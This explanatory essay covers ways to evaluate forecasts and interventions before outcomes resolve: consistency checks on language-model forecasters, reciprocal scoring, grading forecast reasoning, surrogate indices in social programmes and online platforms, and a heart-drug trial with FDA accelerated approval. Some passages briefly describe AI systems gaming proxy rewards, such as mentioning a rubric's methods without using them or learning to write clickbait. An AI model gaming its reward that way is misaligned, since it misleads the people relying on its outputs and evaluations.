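Some forecasting errors are visible before any forecast resolves. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance of a serious flood by 2040 and a 30% chance of one by 2045, at least one number must be wrong, because any flood by 2040 is also a flood by 2045.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this idea into a general test. The tester asks a model several questions whose true answers must have a known relationship, then checks whether the model's answers have the same relationship. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often failed such tests. Some of their forecasts had sporting records getting worse from one year to the next, which is impossible.

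A contradiction does not show which answer is wrong, or that the forecaster is generally bad. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. They rotated or mirrored boards in ways that could not affect the result, but in 0.6% of the positions they tried, the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win).

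One measure of a contradiction's size is how much money someone could make from it without risk. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the city will build a sea wall, an 80% chance that it will avoid a serious flood until 2045 if it builds the wall, and a 30% chance that both will happen. Given the first two forecasts, the chance of both should be 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. A forecaster who believed all three numbers would consider each of the following bets fair, but someone who made all three bets against the forecaster would gain ten cents whatever happened.

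| Bet against the forecaster | No wall | Wall, no flood | Wall and flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $0.30 for a ticket worth $1 if there is a wall and no flood | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| Sell for $0.80 a ticket worth $1 if there is no flood, with a refund if there is no wall | 0 | −0.20 | +0.80 |
| Sell for $0.40 a ticket worth $0.80 if there is a wall | +0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

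*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite are from adding up to 100%, giving more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite gets an inconsistency score of 0.01, the paper's threshold for failure. One who gives 89% and 1% scores about 0.06, even though both totals are ten points from 100%.

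They then tested whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate, using ten kinds of consistency check and forecasters based on eight language models. The questions came from forecasting sites and news articles and had resolved by late August 2024. The table gives the correlation between each measure of inconsistency and the Brier score. A positive number means that forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be less accurate.

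| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities, as in the sea wall example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The exam is a useful comparison because better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. The ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam. The conditional check did much better, but it was the best of ten checks tested on few forecasters, so its result may be partly due to chance.

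Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built a program that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks that the program used, but not reliably better on other checks or against real outcomes. A forecaster can also pass some checks without knowing anything, because answering 50% to every question makes the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

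Consistency checks are therefore better for finding mistakes than for certifying a forecast, and they are less informative once a developer has trained a model to pass them. Whether they predict accuracy over several years is still unknown, but the same paper includes 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers can then compare the models' consistency in 2024 with their accuracy about four years later.

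### Scoring forecasters against one another

A forecaster who will not learn the outcome for decades has little immediate reason to work hard on the answer. Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 to provide one. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group.
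3. The organisers score each prediction by how close it is to that median.

If the other group's members are skilled and trying to find the right answer, a forecaster's best guess of the group's median should be close to their own best guess of the truth. The organisers can pay everyone the same week.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) summarises two studies of reciprocal scoring by Karger and colleagues. The first randomly assigned people to no scoring, scoring against the real outcome, or reciprocal scoring. People under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those without scoring. They were slightly, but not significantly, less accurate than those scored against the real outcome, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the latter group. The setup was closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the truth than to the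 full method, in which two groups score each other. The second study used the method on a question whose outcome nobody could observe, so it showed how to run the method but could not test its accuracy.

The main danger is that both groups make the same mistake. Suppose two groups of superforecasters had scored each other in 2022 on whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and both had a median of 2.3%. Under a squared-error rule, a dissenter who said 40% would have received a penalty of (0.40 − 0.023)² = 0.14, and someone who said 2% would have received almost none. AI did reach that level, so the dissenter's Brier score would have been 0.36 and the other forecaster's 0.96, where lower is better. A dissenter who understood the rules would have reported about 2% and kept the better estimate private. This incentive does the most harm when one person has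 information that the others lack.

Adding more forecasters does not necessarily help. In the summer FutureEval tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the team of ten. Bots that use the same model are likely to share its mistakes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, notes that some developers include a different company's model in their teams because its errors are less similar to the other models' errors.

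Reciprocal scoring works best when it is used to reward effort and the organisers also publish each forecaster's private estimate and reasons. For example, a reader in 2026 could then see that the median forecast for 2045 was 30%, but that two engineers with relevant experience had estimated 60%.

### Judging the reasoning

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, then at the research organisation Ought, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that developers should supervise the steps of an AI system's reasoning instead of rewarding only the final result. They gave as one reason that people could then use AI for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where the results come too late to train on. The approach works only if people can recognise good reasoning without knowing the outcome.

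Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested whether a language model can judge forecasts from their written explanations. They used 55,463 forecasts with explanations from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o rated each explanation for 60 patterns. These included using past frequencies or other statistics, which the researchers expected to go with accuracy, and oversimplifying a complex situation, which they expected to go with error. A statistical model then combined the 60 ratings into one score.

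| Measure | Correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts | Correlation with the accuracy of forecasters over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score from the 60 patterns | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older methods of text analysis | 0.06 | 0.39 |

Much of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts is due to luck, and a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of that variation. Over a season the luck partly averages out, and the correlation of 0.51 accounts for about 26% of the variation. The correlations were similar (0.16 and 0.46) on a separate set of forecasts collected after GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the original results probably did not depend on outcomes in its training data.

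On the explanations that both people and the language model rated, people's ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the model's score. People gave higher ratings to longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. In the separate set of forecasts, however, people judged single forecasts about as well as the model did.

The score was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. A city with twenty forecasts for 2045 could use it to find the ones that need more work, but should be wary of using it to choose the best one. The tournament's questions also stayed open for only weeks or months, so the score favors habits that help with short-range forecasts.

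Good reasoning can still lead to a bad forecast. In December 2024, someone could have noted that mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in 24 years and predicted the next solution around 2048. Forecasting manuals recommend using past frequencies this way, but the prediction was probably off by more than twenty years because AI had changed the rate.

Developers already build this kind of judgement into forecasting agents. In Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July 2026, several models make forecasts and another language model analyses their reasoning before giving the final probability. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that prizewinning bots averaged about 28 language model calls per question, usually divided between research, forecasting, criticism and combining the results. But one prizewinner warned that the model in the last stage was bad at being critical.

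A developer could also use a list like the 60 patterns as a rubric reward, in which a second model grades each explanation and the grade becomes the training signal. The correlations above come from people who did not know about the list, but a model trained on it could learn to mention past frequencies without using them in its forecast. Metaculus found a hint of this problem when it tested instructions for bots, as instructions with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse. The sample was small, but the result suggests that telling a model to use a respected method does not ensure that it uses the method well.

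A grader can more reliably check whether the explanation supports the number. If the explanation gives a 2% chance of collapse each year but the forecast is a 5% chance by 2045, either the arithmetic is wrong or the explanation leaves something out. The grader can find this mismatch today, and the forecaster can correct it.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

The city's engineers mainly want to know what will happen if they build the wall. If the city never builds it, that forecast never resolves. Prediction markets refund every bet on such questions when the condition fails, and Alexander gives this as one reason why the markets have been slow to offer them.

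An AI system can answer conditional questions without a market, but its record on ordinary questions may overstate its skill at conditional ones. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but expected gradual improvement.

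Scoring only the forecasts whose conditions come true can also bias the results. A forecaster who predicts that a policy will fail may persuade the government to reject it, and nobody will score that forecast. The scored cases are mostly policies that the forecaster supported or that the government adopted despite the warning. If each of twenty policies has a 10% chance of adoption, only about two forecasts will resolve, and a forecaster could say almost anything about the least likely policies with little risk of being proved wrong. Choosing some policies by lottery would remove this bias, but few governments would decide something as important as a sea wall that way.

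When a city is deciding whether to build a flood wall, it helps to ask for two forecasts, one for each option. Suppose an adviser gives a 20% chance of a serious flood by 2045 with the wall and a 50% chance without it. One forecast will resolve whichever option the city chooses, so the adviser has a reason to be careful about both. But the wall's estimated benefit is the difference between them, 30 percentage points, and the city will only see what happens under the option it chooses. To judge the difference, its engineers can check the forecasts for contradictions, compare them with other advisers' estimates, examine the reasoning, or look at what happened in similar cities that made the opposite choice.

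## Using early indicators in place of late outcomes

A city that wants to know whether smaller classes raise adult earnings can wait twenty years, or it can look at the pupils' test scores next summer. Test scores are an early indicator, or surrogate, meaning a quantity that people can observe soon and that stands in for an outcome they will observe late. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose indicators that the treatment would have to change in order to change the late outcome.
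2. In older data, where the late outcome is already known, learn how the indicators predict it.
3. Measure the indicators in new cases, with and without the treatment, and use the older relationship to predict the late outcome for each case.
4. Follow some of the new cases to the end, to test whether the relationship still holds.

The fourth step takes as long as it ever did, but the city can act on the third step in the meantime.

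### Prentice's condition and the surrogate index

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when an indicator can replace an outcome. Among people with the same value of the indicator, those who received the treatment and those who did not must have the same chances of each late outcome. If W is the treatment, S the indicator and Y the late outcome, the condition is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

An early indicator can replace a late outcome only if, once someone knows the indicator, learning who received the treatment tells them nothing more about the outcome. A strong correlation between the indicator and the outcome is not enough. Test scores may predict earnings well, but smaller classes may also raise earnings through social skills that the tests do not measure.

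One indicator rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into a single prediction, the surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The index for a person with indicators s and background characteristics x is the average late outcome of people in the older data with the same s and x. The estimated effect of the treatment is the average index of the treated people minus the average index of the untreated. In the simplest case, the analyst uses the older data to get a weight for each indicator. If a reform raises maths and reading scores, the analyst multiplies each gain by its weight and adds the results.

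The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** once the analyst allows for background characteristics, the people who received the treatment do not differ systematically from those who did not. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** Prentice's condition holds for the indicators taken together, given the background characteristics.
- **Comparability:** people with the same indicators and background have the same distribution of late outcomes in the older data as in the new.

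The method is widely usable because the older data do not have to record who received the treatment. But without that record, no dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome, so the analyst cannot test surrogacy or comparability until the late outcomes arrive.

### An example that works and two that fail

Suppose a job-training programme raises the share of people with a job after one year from 40% to 60%. In older data, 70% of people with a job after one year also have one after nine years, as do 30% of people without one after one year. The index therefore predicts nine-year employment of 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46% without the programme and 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% with it, a gain of 8 percentage points.

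The prediction is right as long as the programme affects later employment only by getting people into jobs in the first year.

| | Nine-year employment of those with a job after one year | Nine-year employment of the others | Nine-year employment overall | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 70% | 30% | 46% | |
| Programme that only gets people into early jobs | 70% | 30% | 54% | +8 points |
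| Programme that also gives a qualification employers value later | 80% | 40% | 64% | +18 points |
| Programme that also draws people out of college courses | 60% | 20% | 44% | −2 points |

All three programmes look identical after one year, so the index predicts 8 points for each. The programme in the last row raises the indicator but lowers the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Adding qualifications gained and courses abandoned to the index could fix both failures, but only if someone had recorded them. More data of the same kind would not help because, as Hung and Chen (2026) point out in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, an effect that bypasses the indicators cannot be worked out from data that never show the treatment and the outcome together.

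### Hidden common causes

An indicator can also fail even when the treatment affects the outcome only through it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of a streaming service where people with more free time watch more and also keep their subscriptions longer.

Suppose each extra hour of free time a week leads a subscriber to watch one more hour and, separately, to stay one month longer. Watching that extra hour also makes them stay another month. In the older data, a subscriber who watches one hour more than another therefore stays two months longer, so the index gives each hour a weight of two months. If a new feature gets everyone to watch one more hour, the index will estimate a gain of two months, although the feature adds only one.

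The feature works entirely through viewing, yet Prentice's condition fails. Among people who watch five hours a week, those with the feature have an hour less free time than those without it, so they leave a month sooner. Chen (2026) makes the same point algebraically in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*

The error can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect. For example, a change might lead 900 loyal subscribers to watch two hours more and 100 wavering ones to watch half an hour less. Average viewing would rise by 1.75 hours, but retention would fall, because the loyal subscribers were going to stay anyway and some of the wavering ones would leave.

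Hung and Chen suggest using other measurements as clues to the hidden cause. In job training, for example, test scores from before the programme give some information about ability. Their method still assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the indicators.

### Nine years of employment from six quarters

California's GAIN programme (Greater Avenues for Independence) helped welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. In Riverside county, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and state records covered their employment for 36 quarters. Over those nine years the programme raised the share of people with a job in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points.

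Athey and colleagues tested whether the first few quarters could have predicted this. Their indicators were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each quarter observed so far. They estimated how these related to long-run employment among 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using data on who had been in the programme there, and then applied that relationship to Riverside.

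| Quarters of data used | Effect predicted by the surrogate index | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

An analyst who assumed after six quarters that the effect so far would continue would have predicted almost twice the true gain. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, and the large early effect faded. The index accounted for this fading because the older data showed how often an early job leads to lasting employment. It was about as accurate for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the actual gain was $249.

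The task was somewhat easier than it sounds, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters the analyst had already seen. Those quarters contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points. For the other 30 quarters, the index in effect predicted an average gain of 5.0 points, and the actual gain was 5.3.

Athey and colleagues also used the nine-year outcomes to test the assumptions. With one quarter of data, surrogacy clearly failed, because people in the programme had long-run employment 5.2 points higher than people in the control group with the same early record. With six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparability failed even with six quarters, as Riverside residents did 1.1 points worse in the long run than similar people in the other three places. This probably had little effect on the estimate, because an error that affects the treated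 and untreated groups equally disappears when the analyst subtracts one group's result from the other's.

An analyst in 1990 could not have run these tests. They might have stopped after three quarters and reported 4.2 points, with a narrow margin of error and no sign of a problem. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so nearly all the precision comes from the assumption. Athey and colleagues propose building a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies. If six quarters proved enough for many job-training programmes, someone evaluating a new one would have a better reason to stop there.

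### Gains that appeared only in adulthood

Moving to Opportunity was an American housing experiment that enrolled 4,604 families from public housing in poor areas of five cities between 1994 and 1998. It offered some of the families, chosen at random, vouchers to rent homes in low-poverty neighbourhoods. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) used tax records to follow the children into adulthood. Children who were under 13 when their families used such a voucher to move earned $3,477 a year more in their mid-twenties, 31% above the control group's average. Those who moved as teenagers gained nothing and may have lost a little, perhaps because the move cut them off from friends.

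An earlier evaluation, in 2011, looked at the younger children as adolescents and found no significant effect on their education or risky behaviour. A surrogate index built from those measures would probably have predicted almost no gain in earnings. The move must have changed something by then, but the measures did not detect it.

The first earnings data were also misleading because children who had moved as teenagers reached working age first and dominated the early results, just as questions that resolve early dominate early forecast scores. Chetty and colleagues found that the effect on economic outcomes disappeared when they used only the data up to 2008 and did not separate the children by age.

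Splitting an experiment into subgroups can produce a striking result by chance. But Chetty and Hendren had already seen the pattern in data on more than five million families who moved, and the team went back to the experiment to test for it. When they reassigned the vouchers at random in 5,000 simulations, fewer than 1% produced a subgroup with results as strong as the actual ones across five outcomes.

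Acting on the adolescent results would have been expensive. Chetty and colleagues estimate that a family with two young children would pay roughly $22,400 in extra taxes over the children's lives, at present value, while counselling cost $3,783 for each family that moved.

GAIN was an easier case because its indicators measured the early part of the outcome itself. From the first quarter onward, analysts could observe whether adults in Riverside had jobs. An eight-year-old has no earnings, so an analyst has to predict later earnings from something else.

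### Two weeks or two months at Netflix

Online companies often use an early version of the outcome as their indicator. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 tests of the algorithms that personalise Netflix. The tests had 1,098 arms, each of which gave a different version to a randomly chosen group of members. The researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict each arm's average daily outcome over 63 days, then compared the decisions based on these predictions with those based on the actual 63-day results. An arm counted as worth launching if its effect was positive and statistically significant.

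The decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the arms that the 14-day index would have selected for launch, 79% were also worth launching at 63 days (the precision). Of the arms worth launching at 63 days, the index selected 65% (the recall). For 1,000 arms, those three figures imply roughly the following.

| | Worth launching at 63 days | Not worth launching at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Index says launch | 63 | 17 |
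| Index says do not launch | 34 | 886 |

Precision and recall are more informative than the 95% agreement, because never launching anything would have matched the 63-day results about 90% of the time. The index also never recommended an arm whose measured effect at 63 days was significantly negative, which is reassuring.

The index misses about a third of the good ideas, but a company can run more tests if each one is shorter. To find as many good ideas as before, it needs 1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54 times as many tests, an increase that Zhang and colleagues give as about 53%. Cutting each test from two months to two weeks would allow up to 300% more tests, so they conclude that short tests would probably find more good ideas overall.

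They name three assumptions: the extra ideas must be as good as the existing ones, the gains from separate launches must add up, and an extra test must cost little or nothing. The argument can still hold if the extra ideas are somewhat worse. If the extra tests succeeded only half as often, the company would need about 108% more tests, still well below the maximum. The calculation also counts all successes equally and treats the 17 mistaken launches as harmless.

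A larger uncertainty is whether 63 days is long enough. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so some agreement between the 14-day and 63-day results was inevitable. The comparison also cannot detect a change that members like for two months but that makes them leave after two years.

### When the early and late effects have opposite signs

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that a change that helps in the short run seldom hurts in the long run. Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality or relevance of content, gets more money from players of a game, or alters prices. On Airbnb, for instance, the gap between booking and stay can distort a short pricing test.

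The clearest case comes from Facebook, which switched off several quality controls in the ranking of posts for a random group of users. Removing the controls on clickbait and on pages that exist mainly to carry adverts had the biggest effect. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures than other users, but after two years they were less active.

YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it made the opposite change, lowering the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. An experiment on Bing suggests a mechanism. When Microsoft deliberately made the search results worse, people at first put more effort into refining their searches, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Someone running a short test could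 mistake the extra searches for greater interest.

Experts judge that reversals are rare, but nobody has measured a rate. They believe published work exaggerates reversals because a reversal makes a better story, and Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment with significant results in opposite directions. But platforms run few long experiments, and they stop obviously bad ones early. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

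The size of an effect often changes over time even when its sign does not, and a company needs to know both to decide whether a change is worth its cost. A notification badge at Pinterest raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. In an experiment on the number of adverts at the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

### Learning the link from past experiments

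A platform with many finished experiments can avoid the free-time problem. In a randomized test, the people who get the new feature have as much free time on average as those who do not. If past features that added an hour of viewing lengthened subscriptions by one month, the right weight for an hour of viewing is one month, even if comparing individual subscribers gives a different figure. Bibaut and colleagues build their index this way, and the platform experts prefer this method to using ordinary user records when enough experiments exist.

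Chance differences between groups complicate the method. If the group with the feature happens to contain more people with free time, both its viewing and its retention will look better. Across many experiments with small effects, this produces a correlation between the two measured effects even if none of the features did anything. Sigerson and colleagues describe one solution, which is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and measure the effect on viewing in one half and the effect on retention in the other. The chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, so they no longer create a false correlation.

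In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) treat each experiment as a single data point. Using 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, they predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects over the first 20 days. They train the prediction on the past experiments with the most similar early effects. This doesn't require Prentice's condition to hold for individual users, and they found evidence that it fails in DoorDash's data. A permanent change to an app keeps affecting people after day 20, so the first 20 days can't capture its full effect. But the approach needs a large number of long experiments, and many companies have too few, as does a government that runs one housing experiment every twenty years.

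### Training a system to raise the indicator

An indicator that has predicted an outcome for years can stop doing so when people or programs start trying to raise it. One of the platform experts gave the example of a company that finds a correlation between using its app on day 7 and using it on day 60. The company could raise day-7 use by sending everyone a notification every seven days. In the older data, people used the app on both days because they liked it, but people who open it to clear a notification don't have that reason to return on day 60.

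Suppose every 1% rise in clicks in past tests came with a 0.5% rise in purchases. A system that writes adverts can choose between an informative headline, which raises clicks by 2% and purchases by 1%, and a clickbait headline, which raises clicks by 6% but doesn't change purchases. The index predicts a 1% rise in purchases for the first and 3% for the second, so a system trained on the index will learn to write clickbait. The index was accurate for the headlines in the older data, but training changed which headlines the system wrote. Athey and colleagues use clickbait to illustrate the danger of relying on a single indicator, and compare it to schools that teach to the test. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would help until the system learned to raise that without raising purchases.

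Picking the option with the best score can mislead even without such tricks, because every estimate contains some error. If 1,000 versions of a product all have no effect and the errors follow a bell curve, the best-looking version will on average appear to have an effect about 3.2 standard errors above zero. A system that tries many options and keeps the highest-scoring one therefore tends to pick an option whose error makes it look better than it is. Reinforcement learning does this on a large scale when the reward is an indicator, such as users' approval of a model's advice.

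Early indicators can work as targets when the optimisation is milder. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) chose which digital subscribers of The Boston Globe should receive a discount, using an index of long-term revenue built from six months of payments and reading. Their rule did about as well as one based on the actual long-term outcomes, and better than one based on simple short-term measures. Yang and colleagues say they can rule out large losses from using the index, although Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison had little statistical power. The rule could only decide who got a discount, which left little room to raise the indicators without also raising long-term revenue.

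In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues kept some randomness in who received which offer. This costs a little revenue, since some people get an offer that the rule ranks lower for them, but it lets the newspaper keep measuring each offer's effect and update the rule when subscribers' behaviour changes.

### Testing the link with the cases that have resolved

Cases with known final outcomes can reveal that the link between early indicators and those outcomes has failed, but a small number of cases may not be enough. Chen examined data from an email marketing experiment on 64,000 customers, hiding most of the final outcomes to imitate an early decision. The surrogate index was wrong by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A test that compared the index with an estimate corrected by the known outcomes detected the problem in just 11%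 of the trials. The same test did detect a violation in an advertising experiment with 14 million users. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the link holds unless the sample is very large.

Chen recommends using the resolved cases to correct the index as well as to test it. The method, called prediction-powered inference, estimates the effect as

effect in resolved cases + λ × (predicted effect in all cases − predicted effect in resolved cases)

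where λ says how heavily to rely on the predictions. Suppose the resolved cases show a true gain of 5 points where the index predicted 7, and the index predicts 8 points for all cases together. With λ = 1 the estimate is 5 + (8 − 7) = 6 points. If the index is 2 points too high everywhere, the error appears in both predictions and cancels. With λ = 0 the analyst ignores the predictions and uses only the resolved cases.

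This protection makes the estimate less precise than the index would be if its assumptions held. It also requires the resolved cases to be a random sample of all cases, which they rarely are when cases resolve in the order they began. If customers join steadily over four weeks and each has two weeks to buy something, after two and a half weeks only the first fifth of those who have joined will have final results. They may differ from later customers if, for example, the first week fell before Christmas. The corrected method's intervals can also be unreliable when outcomes are rare. In a sample of 30,000 users with few purchases, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time.

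For a ten-year outcome, there are no resolved cases in the first nine years. The analyst has to use cases from an earlier group, which again requires assuming that the two groups are comparable. A school system that introduces small classes in 2026 could check its index against pupils from 2006, but only by assuming that test scores will predict earnings in 2046 as they do today.

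## Drug approval before the final outcome is known

Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die than other survivors. In the 1980s doctors began giving them drugs that suppress these beats, including encainide and flecainide, which regulators had approved for serious heart-rhythm disorders. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describe a widespread belief that the drugs would also save lives, although earlier trials had not shown that they did. The number of premature beats served as an early indicator of the later outcome, death.

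The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this belief in June 1987:

1. Doctors gave heart attack survivors encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and looked for one that suppressed at least 80% of the patient's premature beats.
2. Patients who got worse or could not tolerate the drugs did not enter the main trial.
3. A random draw assigned each remaining patient either to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo.
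4. The researchers compared deaths in the two groups. They planned to enrol 4,400 patients and follow them for three years.

They stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989. By then they had followed patients for an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 56 | 25 |
| Cardiac arrests that the patient survived | 7 | 1 |
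| Deaths and cardiac arrests together | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Everyone in the drug group had responded well on the early indicator, but their death rate was more than twice the placebo group's. The trial is an example of the surrogate paradox. When the final results appeared, researchers still did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

A pilot study of 500 patients had found no major toxicity, but it was too small to show an effect on deaths, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The pilot compared four drugs with a placebo, so each group had about 100 patients if the groups were equal. At the death rates in the table, about seven patients would have died in each drug group and three in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

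The trial also included only people who had had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went beyond the evidence by extending the warning to patients with other heart conditions.

### Looking at the results before a trial ends

The researchers could stop early because they had planned interim analyses, which check the results while a trial is still running. With these analyses, a trial can end as soon as a treatment is clearly harmful, clearly beneficial or very unlikely to prove useful.

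Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. A useless treatment has a 5% chance of passing one ordinary significance test, but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of five tests spaced evenly through the trial. Statisticians therefore set a stricter boundary for each check to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at the level they chose. They measure a trial's progress by the number of events, such as deaths, because a trial with many patients and few deaths still provides little information. The heart trial's planners expected 425 sudden deaths in total and later lowered that estimate to 300.

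An independent board first examined the results in September 1988. It knew the two groups only by code letters, so it could not tell which was taking the drugs. The table gives the sudden deaths in each group and a rough calculation of the gap between them in standard errors. An ordinary test of statistical significance requires a gap of about two.

| | Drug | Placebo | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
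| September 1988, as the board saw it | 19 | 3 | 3.4 |
| September 1988, with deaths reported later | 22 | 10 | 2.1 |
| April 1989, without moricizine and its placebo | 33 | 9 | 3.7 |

The board decided that 22 deaths were too few to act on and planned to meet again in six months. Ten more deaths had occurred by September but had not been reported to the board, and seven of them were in the placebo group. DeMets and Friedman report that the gap in deaths the board saw between the two groups would have crossed the boundary for harm, but that the corrected gap would not have. If the board had stopped the trial at once, it would have had to explain why the evidence of harm then became weaker.

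Before the April meeting, staff asked the hospitals for any unreported deaths. The gap was still large, and the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide after only about 15% of the expected events had occurred. The extra months exposed more patients to harmful drugs. But many people outside the trial were also taking the drugs, and their doctors might not have changed their practice on weaker evidence.

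The trial of moricizine continued, now with a placebo group from the first day. In the original trial, every patient took a drug during the opening phase, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused the deaths in those weeks. In the first two weeks of treatment in the new version, 17 patients died on moricizine and three on the placebo. Some of the harm could therefore have been detected within two weeks, and the original design caused part of the delay in finding it.

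### How accelerated approval works

Interim analyses help less when deaths come slowly, as they do with many cancers, because the early checks contain too few of them. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease reach patients on the strength of an early indicator. The FDA approves each use of a drug, called an indication, separately:

1. The company shows that the drug changes an early indicator that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For cancer this is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink.
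2. The FDA approves the drug for that indication on the condition that the company keeps testing it. Doctors can now prescribe it.
3. The company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug really benefits patients, for example by helping them live longer.
4. If the FDA accepts the evidence, it converts the approval to a regular one. If not, it can withdraw the indication.

The original approval is often based on limited evidence. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 cancer indications that the FDA later converted to full approval. The main trials behind the original approvals had a median of 143 patients, and 69% had no comparison group.

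Ian Liu and colleagues followed 46 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports that after a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, 22% were off the market, and 15% still had trials under way. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life.

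These percentages correspond to 29 conversions and 20 indications with a demonstrated benefit, so the FDA converted at least nine indications without a demonstrated benefit. It could do so because it often accepts another early indicator as confirmation. Of 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, 40% were based on overall survival and 44% on progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse. Most of the others were based on tumour response. The FDA's records can therefore show a case as resolved when nobody knows whether the drug lengthens life.

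One reason to accept a measure other than survival is that patients with slower cancers often receive further treatments after the trial drug, which blur the comparison of survival. Edward Cliff, the senior author of the study, recommends collecting good data on quality of life in such cases. He also warns that the FDA loses much of its leverage once it converts an approval, because getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug then becomes harder.

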